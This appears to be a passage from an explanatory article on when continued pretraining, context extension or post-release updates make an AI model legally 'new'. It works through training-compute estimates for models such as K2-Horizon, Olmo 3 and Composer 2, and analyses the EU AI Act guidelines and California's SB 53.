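# When does an updated AI model count as a new model? Continued pretraining, longer context and updates after release

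## What is a model, and what depends on whether it is new?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by computing how likely each possible next piece is. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Developers release new versions often but seldom train one from scratch. They may train an existing model further, lengthen the texts it can handle, derive several products from one long training run, replace the model behind a product while keeping the product's name, or keep training a model that customers already use (continual training). It is not obvious whether the result counts as a new model. The question matters because lawmakers have attached duties to models, based in particular on how much computation was used to train them.

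### From a first run to a released product

A neural network has an architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and connections, and weights (also called parameters), the numbers on those connections. Training changes the weights and usually leaves the architecture alone. A finished model is stored as a file of numbers plus a description of how to use them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes six open models. The flagship has about 379 billion weights in a 758 GB file, and the smallest model fits in 2.2 GB.

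In each training step, the software feeds the network a batch of text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), measures how badly the network predicted each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The K2 Team took about 507,000 such steps with its flagship before it started shaping the model into a product. A checkpoint is a saved state of the weights. The team saved one roughly every 250 steps so that it could go back if something went wrong, deleted most of them over time to save storage, and published 68 for the flagship. A checkpoint that a developer offers to users, often with a date in its name, is called a snapshot.

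Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The flagship model learned to predict the next token from 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, in sequences of 8,192 tokens.

Mid-training continues the same training on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text, about 1.9 trillion tokens for the K2 Team. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, usually falls during this stage, and the team cut it to a tenth of its peak. During mid-training the team also raised the model's context length, the number of tokens it can take in at once, from 8k to 32k, then 128k, then 512k. It did this by training on longer sequences and adjusting the part of the network that encodes a token's position.

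Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant. Its two main forms are supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training favours whatever scored well. The *K2-Horizon* team started from the last mid-training checkpoint and used reinforcement learning to train five specialist models in areas such as search and tool use. It then merged their weights into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens.

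Developers do not agree on where mid-training begins and ends. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) says the term lacks a standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes long-context extension among the purposes of mid-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a narrower recipe that mixes domain-specific data, restarts training, and lowers the learning rate linearly to zero.

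The vagueness matters in practice because mid-training is hard to tell apart from continued pretraining, the further training of an already trained base model on large amounts of raw text or code. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, describes an example in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It took Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and trained it on a code-heavy mix, mostly in sequences of 32k tokens. It then extended the context to 256k tokens, fine-tuned the model briefly on coding tasks, and ran large-scale reinforcement learning. The K2 Team went through much the same stages. The main difference is that Cursor started from another company's checkpoint.

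One pretraining run can also be the basis for several releases. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI pretrained a base model and gave it three kinds of post-training. This produced Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering; Olmo 3 Instruct, which gives short, direct answers; and Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which is meant for research and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The shared run is the trunk, and the separate training each release receives afterwards is its branch.

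### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Cumulative training compute also includes the operations from every earlier stage that led to the model. Organizations differ on what they include. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, asks developers of the largest models to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, but lets them leave out evaluations and failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page, which documents a widely used database of models, includes a pretrained base model's compute in the total but records fine-tuning compute in a separate column.

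For a language model, a short formula gives most of the answer:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from two passes through the network. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, so four more. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gets the same rule by adding up the operations in each layer, leaving out those for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. This approximation is fair for shorter sequences but worse for long ones.

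Many recent models need one correction. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, in most of its layers and sends each token through only a few of them. In the K2 flagship each token uses 8 of 192 such experts per layer, plus a shared one. Leaving aside the matrices that convert tokens to and from internal representations, the model has 376 billion parameters, of which 23.59 billion are active for any given token. P should be the active number, since idle experts do no arithmetic:

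- Pretraining: 6 × 23.59 billion × 15.10 trillion ≈ 2.14 × 10^24 FLOP
- Mid-training: 6 × 23.59 billion × 1.91 trillion ≈ 0.27 × 10^24 FLOP
- Together: about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 376 billion parameters in the calculation would give 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining alone, sixteen times too much. That would put the model above 10^25 FLOP, the level past which the AI Act presumes that a model has the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The correct figure is about a quarter of that level.

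Other choices change the result much less. Counting the output matrix, which takes computation on every token, would add about 6.5%, and counting supervised fine-tuning would add another 2%. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%. The formula fits reinforcement learning badly because much of the computation goes into generating attempts, which needs only forward passes.

Synthetic data could matter more. About 10 trillion of the flagship's pretraining tokens are machine-generated. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, but not the compute used to generate publicly available data. The K2 Team released its pretraining data, so a laboratory that trained an identical model but kept the data private would have to report more compute.

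A second method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. The two methods can be compared on Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained their 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. They reported using 512 Nvidia H100 chips for about 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 days. At the peak speed that the Commission uses for this chip, 989 trillion operations a second, these chips could have performed about 3.5 × 10^24 operations in that time. The two figures agree if the chips ran at 30% of peak, the low end of the 30–50% that Epoch AI gives as typical for large runs. The reported days include time lost to crashes, which would push average utilisation toward that low end.

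### Added-compute ratio and base share

To say how much an update changed a model, people compare the compute of the further training with the compute of the base. They do it in two ways that are easy to confuse. The added-compute ratio, r, divides the added compute by the base model's compute. The base share, s, divides the base model's compute by the total. Each follows from the other:

s = 1 ÷ (1 + r)

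r = (1 − s) ÷ s

The ratio and the share are both used in practice, which can cause confusion. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which uses the ratio, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Cursor used the share. Lee Robinson, a vice president at the company, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final Composer 2 model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

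A base share of a quarter means that Cursor used three times as much compute as had gone into Kimi K2.5. Mistaking that quarter for the added-compute ratio would understate the ratio by a factor of twelve and place Composer 2 below the Commission's threshold, when by Robinson's figure its ratio is nine times the threshold. His figure is a round number from a company executive, but any base share between 20% and 30% gives a ratio between 4 and 2.3, still well above the threshold.

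When the further training leaves the architecture unchanged, the 6 and the P in the added compute and the base compute cancel, so the ratio is added tokens divided by base tokens. For the K2 flagship, with the end of pretraining as the base, the ratio for mid-training is 1.91 ÷ 15.10, or about 0.13.

For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training twice in parallel, with 100 billion tokens in each run, and merged the results. Context extension took another 100 billion tokens. The Commission counts the compute behind all merged weights, so the better figure is 300 billion over 5.5 trillion, or 0.055. Counting only one mid-training run would give 0.036.

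| Case | Added-compute ratio | Base share |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, mid-training and context extension | 0.055 | 95% |
| K2-Horizon flagship, mid-training | 0.13 | 89% |
| The Commission's line for modified models | 0.33 | 75% |
| Added training equal to the base | 1 | 50% |
| Composer 2, on Robinson's figure | 3 | 25% |

The token shortcut assumes that each token takes the same amount of compute in both stages, which stops being true when sequences get much longer or when a developer adds parameters. It also assumes ordinary training, but Cursor's share of the work includes reinforcement learning, so nobody can convert Robinson's quarter into a number of tokens.

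### Three senses of "new"

In the literal sense, a model is new whenever its weights differ. This sense is the easiest to check, since anyone with both sets of weights can compare them, but it is the least useful on its own. By this standard, the K2 Team made half a million models while developing one flagship. Its compressed builds, which store the same weights at lower precision to run on smaller machines, would also be new models, even though they are meant to behave the same.

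Most users identify a model by its product name. Developers choose names based on their own judgement about marketing and version numbers, so names correspond only loosely to the weights. Ettinger and colleagues used the name Olmo 3.1 Think for a version that had received longer reinforcement learning. The K2 Team kept the names of its 3.7B and 7B models even though it trained later checkpoints to stop the models from falling into repetitive loops, and it reported two of its benchmark scores from those checkpoints.

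A provider can also redirect a model name, called an alias, to a new snapshot without users changing anything. Users may also be unable to tell a model's origin from its name. eWeek reported that Cursor confirmed where Composer 2 came from after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company about it.

The last sense is legal. A law has to define what its duties apply to, which may not match a file or a name. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with its large pretraining run, and anything the same provider later develops from that run to be the same model. Other considerations apply to downstream modifiers, who change someone else's model without acting on the maker's behalf.

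Whether Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct are one model or two depends on the sense of "model" used. They have different weights, names and uses. On the Commission's reading they would be one model, because one organisation derived both from the same pretraining run. If an unrelated company had produced an Instruct with identical weights from the published base, the legal analysis would have a different starting point.

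### What depends on the answer

Several duties and dates turn on the legal sense, in the EU and under some US state laws. The EU's versions show the range:

- Compute thresholds. The question is whether the base model's compute counts toward the updated model's total. For the K2 flagship's mid-training, the answer separates 0.27 × 10^24 from 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Notification. A provider whose model meets the 10^25 threshold, or will meet it, has at most two weeks to tell the Commission.
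- Published reports. Providers must publish a summary of the content they trained on, and an update may call for a new summary or a revision of the old one.
- Safety tests. Evaluators test particular weights, so after an update someone has to decide whether the old results still hold.
- Transition deadlines. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An updated version of an older model either keeps the later date or loses it.

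*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025. It forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much compute the industry will have and how developers will divide it among models. Kumar and Manning warn that they did not count models modified by other companies, which could raise the number of regulated models above their forecast. Counting each developer's successive releases as one model, as the Commission does, would probably lower the number.

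## When does European law treat a changed model as a new one?

The EU's AI Act has no rule for telling an updated model from a new one. According to its preamble, general-purpose AI models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the preamble doesn't specify how much modification that takes or whether it matters who does it. Under guidelines the European Commission published on 18 July 2025, the answer depends mainly on who does the further training.

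A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's working test is whether the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from text. The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it has said it will base its enforcement on this interpretation. The interpretation covers only the AI Act, so a court deciding a liability claim could use a different test for when a changed model counts as new.

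### One lifecycle for the provider's own training

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". This is the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities, not the smaller experiments that may come before it. Anything the provider does to the model from then on, or has others do on its behalf, belongs to the same model, whether it happens before or after release. This includes mid-training, post-training, context extension and later updates, even if the provider gives the result a new version number.

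The Commission says it reads "model" broadly because developers build models through an iterative and interlinked process, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Its examples are distillation (training one model to imitate another), quantisation (storing weights at lower precision) and merging weights. This supports a broad reading in general, but it does not explain why the provider and an outsider should get different rules, since outsiders use the same techniques.

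The provider's duties continue when an updated model counts as the same model. The provider must keep the technical documentation up to date and apply its copyright policy throughout the model's lifecycle. If the model is among the most advanced, the provider must also keep assessing and reducing its risks. However, it does not have to treat the update as a separate model, which would need its own documents and, if the original is an older model, would have an earlier deadline.

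The guidelines set no upper limit on how much training compute a provider can add to its own model without creating a new one. If Moonshot AI had itself done the further training that Cursor did on Kimi K2.5, with an added-compute ratio of about 3, the result would still count as Kimi K2.5 under the Act. The obvious way for a provider to create a new model is to do another large pretraining run.

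If a provider takes an old checkpoint and trains it on ten trillion tokens of general text, the run probably does not start a new lifecycle, because the Commission puts "any subsequent development" by the provider inside the existing lifecycle, with no exception for size. The law firm Orrick reads the text the same way in *EU Commission* (2025) and concludes that a provider's later work on its own pretraining run never creates a new model. One could still argue that such a run starts a new lifecycle, because the Commission's description of a large pretraining run does not require it to start from random weights.

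It can also be unclear who modified the model. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without giving them the weights. The Commission says it would decide such cases individually, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. A customer who uploads examples to a provider's fine-tuning service could therefore reasonably argue that the provider made the change.

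### The one-third criterion for outsiders

A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The Commission borrows the idea of a significant change from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, which says that a major change to a product's performance, purpose or type can make it a new product.

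Since a significant change is hard to measure, the European Commission uses compute as an indicator. Someone who modifies a model counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model in ways that regulators and downstream businesses need to know about, and to use enough new data for the copyright rules to matter. For the most advanced models, it also says that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how so much further training would change the risks.

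The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens (C ≈ 6 × P × D), so training on the same text takes more compute for a larger model. Under the fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP that the Commission first proposed, a modifier could train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 560 billion tokens before reaching it, but the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on only about 17 billion. With a relative threshold, the parameters cancel out and only the token counts matter.

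The rule is also uneven because it lets a modifier add more training to a heavily trained model before taking on duties. A modifier would need about 1.8 trillion tokens to pass a third of Olmo 3's pretraining, but about 5 trillion for the K2 flagship, which was trained on more text. This may be reasonable if each additional token changes a heavily trained model less, but the Commission does not make that argument.

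A more serious objection is that compute is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on Technology's Legal Edge, lawyers report seeing institutions fine-tune openly available models on fairly small datasets, with far less than a third of the original compute, and quickly get material changes in capability. They advise both providers and modifiers to consider whether a significant change has produced a new model. This is sound advice for modifiers, because the one-third figure is only an indicator of significant change, but it seems overcautious for providers, because the Commission applies the significant-change test only to other actors.

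The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities, but considers it the most suitable measure for now because developers can estimate it fairly easily. In its FAQ, it treats the threshold as firmer than in the guidelines, telling modifiers that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they pass the one-third mark. A small company could reasonably rely on that. A company whose fine-tuning used little compute but gave a model dangerous new abilities would have less reason to, because the Commission keeps the right to assess each case individually.

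An outsider that becomes a provider by modifying a model usually has lighter duties than the original provider. Its technical documentation has to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU. It does not need the documentation or the representative if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence, publishes the weights and does not charge for them, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

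These concessions are narrower if the base model is in the systemic-risk class, the Act's category for the most advanced models. The Commission presumes that the modified model is in that class too. The modifier must notify the Commission and take on the duties of a systemic-risk provider, including risk assessment and cybersecurity, and the open-source exemptions no longer apply.

### When the base model's compute is unknown

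Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission replaces it with a fixed number:

- If the base model is in the systemic-risk class, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

These fallbacks are usually much stricter than the normal rule because they are calculated as if the base model had only just qualified for its class. The K2 flagship took about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the normal threshold is a third of that, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A modifier who didn't know the training compute would have to use a threshold 24 times lower. For a systemic-risk model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the fallback would be five times lower than the normal threshold.

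A modifier therefore has reason to find out or estimate the base compute, and a developer that wants others to build on its model has reason to publish that figure. Modifiers can often estimate it. For example, the K2 Team and the Allen Institute for AI publish parameter and token counts, so anyone modifying their models can apply the formula. The fallback matters mainly for models whose developers publish the weights but not the amount of training data.

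### What the Commission counts

"Training compute" has two meanings in the guidelines. For ordinary general-purpose models, the European Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. For systemic-risk models, and when deciding whether a model belongs in that class, it counts cumulative training compute, which includes more or less all compute that improved the model's capabilities.

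Continued pretraining never resets the cumulative compute count. If a developer starts a run from an existing checkpoint, the compute used to produce that checkpoint counts toward the new total, as it does when weights are merged. The text does not limit this rule to the developer's own checkpoints.

Private synthetic data can add a lot to a model's training compute, because discarded samples count too. Suppose a model with 300 billion active parameters generates 1 trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text needs only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter per token, so this takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer kept only one token in ten, it would have to generate 10 trillion tokens to get 1 trillion, which would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than half the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

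Besides evaluations, failed experiments and the generation of public synthetic data, the Commission lets developers leave out:

- research that helped only by teaching the developers something;
- the training of a parent model used for distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- repeated calculations done to save memory.

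Under the exemption for parent models, a developer could spend 5 × 10^25 FLOP training a large model, use it to train a smaller one, and count none of that compute toward the smaller model. The developer would count only the compute the parent used to generate text privately for that purpose. A developer that starts from the large model's weights has to count all of the large model's training compute, even though both methods transfer capability from one model to another.

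The two meanings of training compute also affect Composer 2. Robinson's figure gives an added-compute ratio of 3, but part of Cursor's compute went into reinforcement learning, where the model generates large numbers of attempts. If Kimi K2.5 is an ordinary general-purpose model under the Act, it is unclear whether generating those attempts contributes directly to parameter updates. This probably does not change the outcome, because the ratio would fall below a third only if less than a ninth of the compute Cursor added counted.

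Modifications close to the threshold are harder to judge because the ratio depends on two estimates, and the Commission's 30% margin applies to each. If a company calculates a ratio of one third but its two estimates are off by 30% in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 0.18 or as high as 0.62. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions, and doing so is probably a modifier's best protection in such cases.

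### The same training in different hands

Suppose a company has a general-purpose model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The company then trains it further. An unrelated company starts from the same published weights, does exactly the same further training and sells the result, so the two finished models are identical.

| Added compute (FLOP) | Added-compute ratio | Total (FLOP) | If the provider does it | If an outsider does it |
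|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^24 | 0.125 | 9 × 10^24 | Same model, ordinary duties | No provider duties |
| 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.31 | 1.05 × 10^25 | Same model, now presumed to carry systemic risk | No provider duties |
| 4 × 10^24 | 0.5 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Same model, now presumed to carry systemic risk | Outsider becomes a provider, and the total is above 10^25 |

In the first row the difference is small. The provider has to update its documents and the outsider has nothing to do.

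In the second row, a provider that does the extra training itself passes 10^25 FLOP in total, so it must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. If an outsider does the same training, the model has the same weights and the same total, but the ratio is below a third, so the outsider is not a provider under the Commission's indicator. The original provider's duties concern its own version, which stayed below 10^25 FLOP. The troubling result is that nobody has to assess the outsider's version for systemic risk unless the Commission decides that the change was significant despite the low ratio.

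This can happen whenever the base model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train, because adding a third more compute then takes the total past 10^25. The range is fairly narrow, but models just below a regulatory threshold may well be popular to build on.

In the third row, the outsider becomes a provider. The Commission does not discuss this situation in its section on modifiers, but inherited weights count toward the cumulative total, so the outsider's model should be presumed to carry systemic risk. The outsider would then have heavier duties than the original provider has for the base model.

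If the provider hires the second company to do the training on its behalf, the outsider column no longer applies and everything belongs to the provider's lifecycle. The same weights can therefore count as a new model or not, depending on whether the provider commissioned the training.

### What the April 2025 draft proposed

Three months earlier, the Commission had planned a different rule, under which a provider could turn its own model into a new one by modifying it. The rule appeared in the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which opened on 22 April 2025 and was run by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The draft separated "distinct models" from "model versions". Under the draft, another large pretraining run always produced a distinct model, and so did a big enough modification.

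An update was big enough to create a distinct model if it used more than a fixed amount of compute, which was the same for providers and outsiders. For the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, the threshold was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the 10^22 that the AI Office then used to identify a general-purpose model. For the systemic-risk duties, it was about 3 × 10^24, a third of 10^25. An update between the two thresholds could therefore count as a distinct model for documentation purposes but only as a new version for safety purposes.

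The lower limit would have covered a lot of routine work. The K2 Team's supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens took about 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 14 times the limit. Olmo 3's context extension took about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, around 6 times the limit. Under the draft, either stage could have produced a distinct model that needed its own documentation and training summary.

The draft also had a second test for outsiders, which the Commission left out of the final guidelines. If the base model was below 10^25 FLOP but the base and the modification together exceeded it, the AI Office would presume that the modifier was a systemic-risk provider, as long as the modifier knew or should have known the base compute. This test would have covered the second row of the table above.

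The Commission does not say why it stopped letting a provider's own modifications create new models, beyond a general remark that models are hard to delineate. It does explain that it raised the general-purpose threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP because several of its reference models were research projects by non-commercial groups, which it thought unrepresentative. It received comments from hundreds of stakeholders and consulted the member states and outside experts. Developers may well have pointed out how much ordinary post-training the draft would have counted as creating new models, but that is a guess.

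The draft had two advantages. An update that used a great deal of compute would have led to a new set of documents, which outsiders could have followed more easily than a single document that the provider keeps revising. The same training would also have had more similar consequences whoever did it. The final rule is simpler for providers, who don't have to measure each update against a threshold to find out whether they have a new model.

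### Older models and the 2027 date

The lifecycle rule most immediately affects models that were already on the EU market when the duties began on 2 August 2025. Article 111(3) of the Act gives their providers until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission says this deadline covers these models "throughout their entire lifecycle".

Suppose a company released a model in the EU in May 2025. In March 2026 it continues the model's pretraining, using half as much compute as the original pretraining, adds reinforcement learning, and releases the result under a higher version number. On the Commission's reading this is still the May 2025 model, so the company has until August 2027 to publish a training summary, even for data it added in 2026. If the company had trained the 2026 release from scratch, the duties would have applied from the day of release.

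An outsider that did the same training in March 2026, with a ratio of one half, would be the provider of a modified model placed on the market in 2026. The Commission does not address this case, but the natural conclusion is that the outsider's duties would apply immediately and be limited to the modification. The original developer, which has a longer history and probably a larger budget, gets an additional 17 months.

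The rule therefore gives developers a temporary reason to keep building on an old pretraining run, though it is unlikely to be the main one, since continued training also saves compute. A company that had finished pretraining by 2 August 2025 but had put nothing from that run on the EU market gets no extension.

The Act treats AI systems differently from the models inside them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems that were in use before the rules for them start to apply come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An old model, by contrast, keeps its later deadline however much its provider changes it.

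Besides the 2027 date, providers of older models are allowed not to retrain them or make them unlearn data where that is impossible for past actions, where information about the data is missing, or where recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify such gaps. The AI Office's draft limited this exemption to models "already trained before 2 August 2025". The final wording drops that limit, although a provider that chose its data in 2026 would struggle to claim that the records were unavailable.

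### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that took effect a few days earlier, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

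The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries or held informal talks with the AI Office. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

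The definition of a model could first come into dispute over the requests about training summaries. A company with no summary for a 2026 release could reply that the release is an update of a model it sold before August 2025, so the summary is not due until August 2027. That would be a good answer under the Commission's reading if the company could show that both releases came from the same pretraining run.

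## When do US state laws treat a changed model as a new one?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of the most advanced models, and the three laws share most of their wording. Each requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, so a developer gains little by calling a release an update. The laws largely leave developers to decide what counts as substantial. It is also unclear whether a company that continues training someone else's model has to count the compute used to train the original.

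California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

### Which models SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws). A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, has general uses and can adapt to many different tasks. The threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about 40 times the compute used to train the K2 flagship.

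The count of computing operations is cumulative, covering the original training run and any reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or "other material modifications" the developer later applies to the model. Continued pretraining and context extension are not on the list, but both would normally count as material modifications. If a laboratory pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses 4 × 10^25 for continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model, although neither stage reaches the threshold alone.

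SB 53's rules for counting compute are much less detailed than the European Commission's. They don't cover synthetic data, failed experiments or the margin of error in an estimate, and the law doesn't mention distillation. Justin Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, suggests that the state may have to count the teacher model's compute. Otherwise, he argues, a developer could train a large model and distil it into a smaller one that has similar abilities but stays below the threshold.

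This gap is probably smaller than Curl implies when one company trains both models. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, even if it never releases that model, so training the teacher would already bring the company under the law. The company would avoid only a report on the smaller model. The gap is wider when the teacher belongs to another company.

### When an update needs a report

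A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including their affiliates', must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can include all of this in its system card, a long document describing a model and its safety tests.

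To deploy a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. An update that stays inside the company therefore needs no transparency report, no matter how much training it involved.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer decides when its models are "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. The law gives no compute figure for a substantial modification, and the company sets the criteria itself, but it must follow them. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. It must not make materially false statements about its compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide *California's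 SB 53*.

A company's framework may not settle whether a modification is substantial, because the duty to report is in a separate clause and depends on the statute's own phrase. For example, a framework might treat only a new pretraining run as substantial. If the company then used reinforcement learning to give an existing model much stronger hacking abilities and released it without a report, the attorney general could argue that the model was substantially modified regardless of the framework. The company could reply that the legislature left it to developers to choose the method for deciding this. Both arguments are reasonable, but the company's would be weaker the further its criteria were from the ordinary meaning of the statute's words.

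Frontier developers with less revenue don't have to publish a framework, so they must interpret the phrase without one. Their report is short, so the easy and safe course is to publish a report whenever they are in doubt.

A weakness of this arrangement is that a developer who decides an update is not substantial doesn't have to announce or explain that decision. Outsiders would have to notice that an update came out without a report, then compare the update with the framework. They could rarely do this well, because they usually don't know how much training the update involved.

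SB 53 is stricter than the European guidelines in one respect. Building on an old pretraining run can postpone a developer's duties until August 2027 in the EU, but not under SB 53. A frontier model released in 2025 needs a report only once its developer deploys a substantially modified version.

### Does a company inherit the compute of a model it did not train?

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it to answer customers' questions, using 10^22 more. The fine-tuned model is a frontier model because the operation count includes the original training run. It is harder to say whether the company is a frontier developer.

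SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and adds a condition about compute. The condition is that "the person has used, or intends to use" at least as much compute to train the model as would meet the frontier-model threshold. There are two ways to read this:

- Inherited compute. The threshold comes with its own counting rule, which includes the original run, so the company counts the base model's 1.5 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier developer.
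- Own compute. The person must have used that much compute, and this company used only 10^22, so it is not a frontier developer.

Curl cautiously takes the first view, writing that the statute "seems to say yes" to counting the base model's compute. He relies on the definition of a frontier model and doesn't discuss the words about what the person has used. *More on SB 53*, published in the newsletter Out of Control while the bill was before the legislature, takes the second view. It quotes the words about the person and concludes that companies that fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations. A commenter disputed this, pointing to the counting rule and asking why the original run would not be included for someone who fine-tunes.

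The own-compute reading, which counts only a developer's own compute, seems to fit the text better. One definition describes a model and the other a person, so a model can be a frontier model even though the last company to train it is not a frontier developer. If training any model above the threshold were enough, the legislature would not have needed to specify what "the person has used". This argument isn't conclusive, because the phrase also covers a developer whose training run is still in progress.

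SB 53 also directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definition so that it applies to developers "who are themselves at the frontier" of AI development. A company that fine-tunes a customer-service chatbot is not at the frontier. But this is a goal for future revisions, so a court might give it little weight when interpreting the current wording.

Each reading has awkward results. If a company that fine-tunes a model inherits the compute used to train it, the law covers businesses that its drafters probably didn't have in mind. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively and might be covered if it fine-tuned one. Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor the state could be sure whether the model is above the compute threshold.

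If only a company's own compute counts, some powerful models have no responsible developer. One company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publish the weights, and another could add 9 × 10^25 more. The final model would have taken 1.8 × 10^26 operations, but neither company would have used more than 10^26. Curl worries that application companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could avoid the law by fine-tuning open models. The two readings differ less when the later company does most of the training, as a Cursor executive says Cursor did with Composer 2.

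Curl proposes counting cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and leave out Airbnb. California would have to amend the statute and define a substantial AI business, and that definition could be as hard to apply as the current wording.

The newsletter Out of Control asked whether the company that first trained an open-weight model must publish a new report if someone else substantially modifies it. The newsletter proposed a sentence to rule this out, but the enacted law does not contain it. The risk to the original developer still looks small, because the duty arises when a developer deploys the modified version, and a developer that never makes that version available to anyone hasn't deployed it.

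### How SB 1047 divided responsibility

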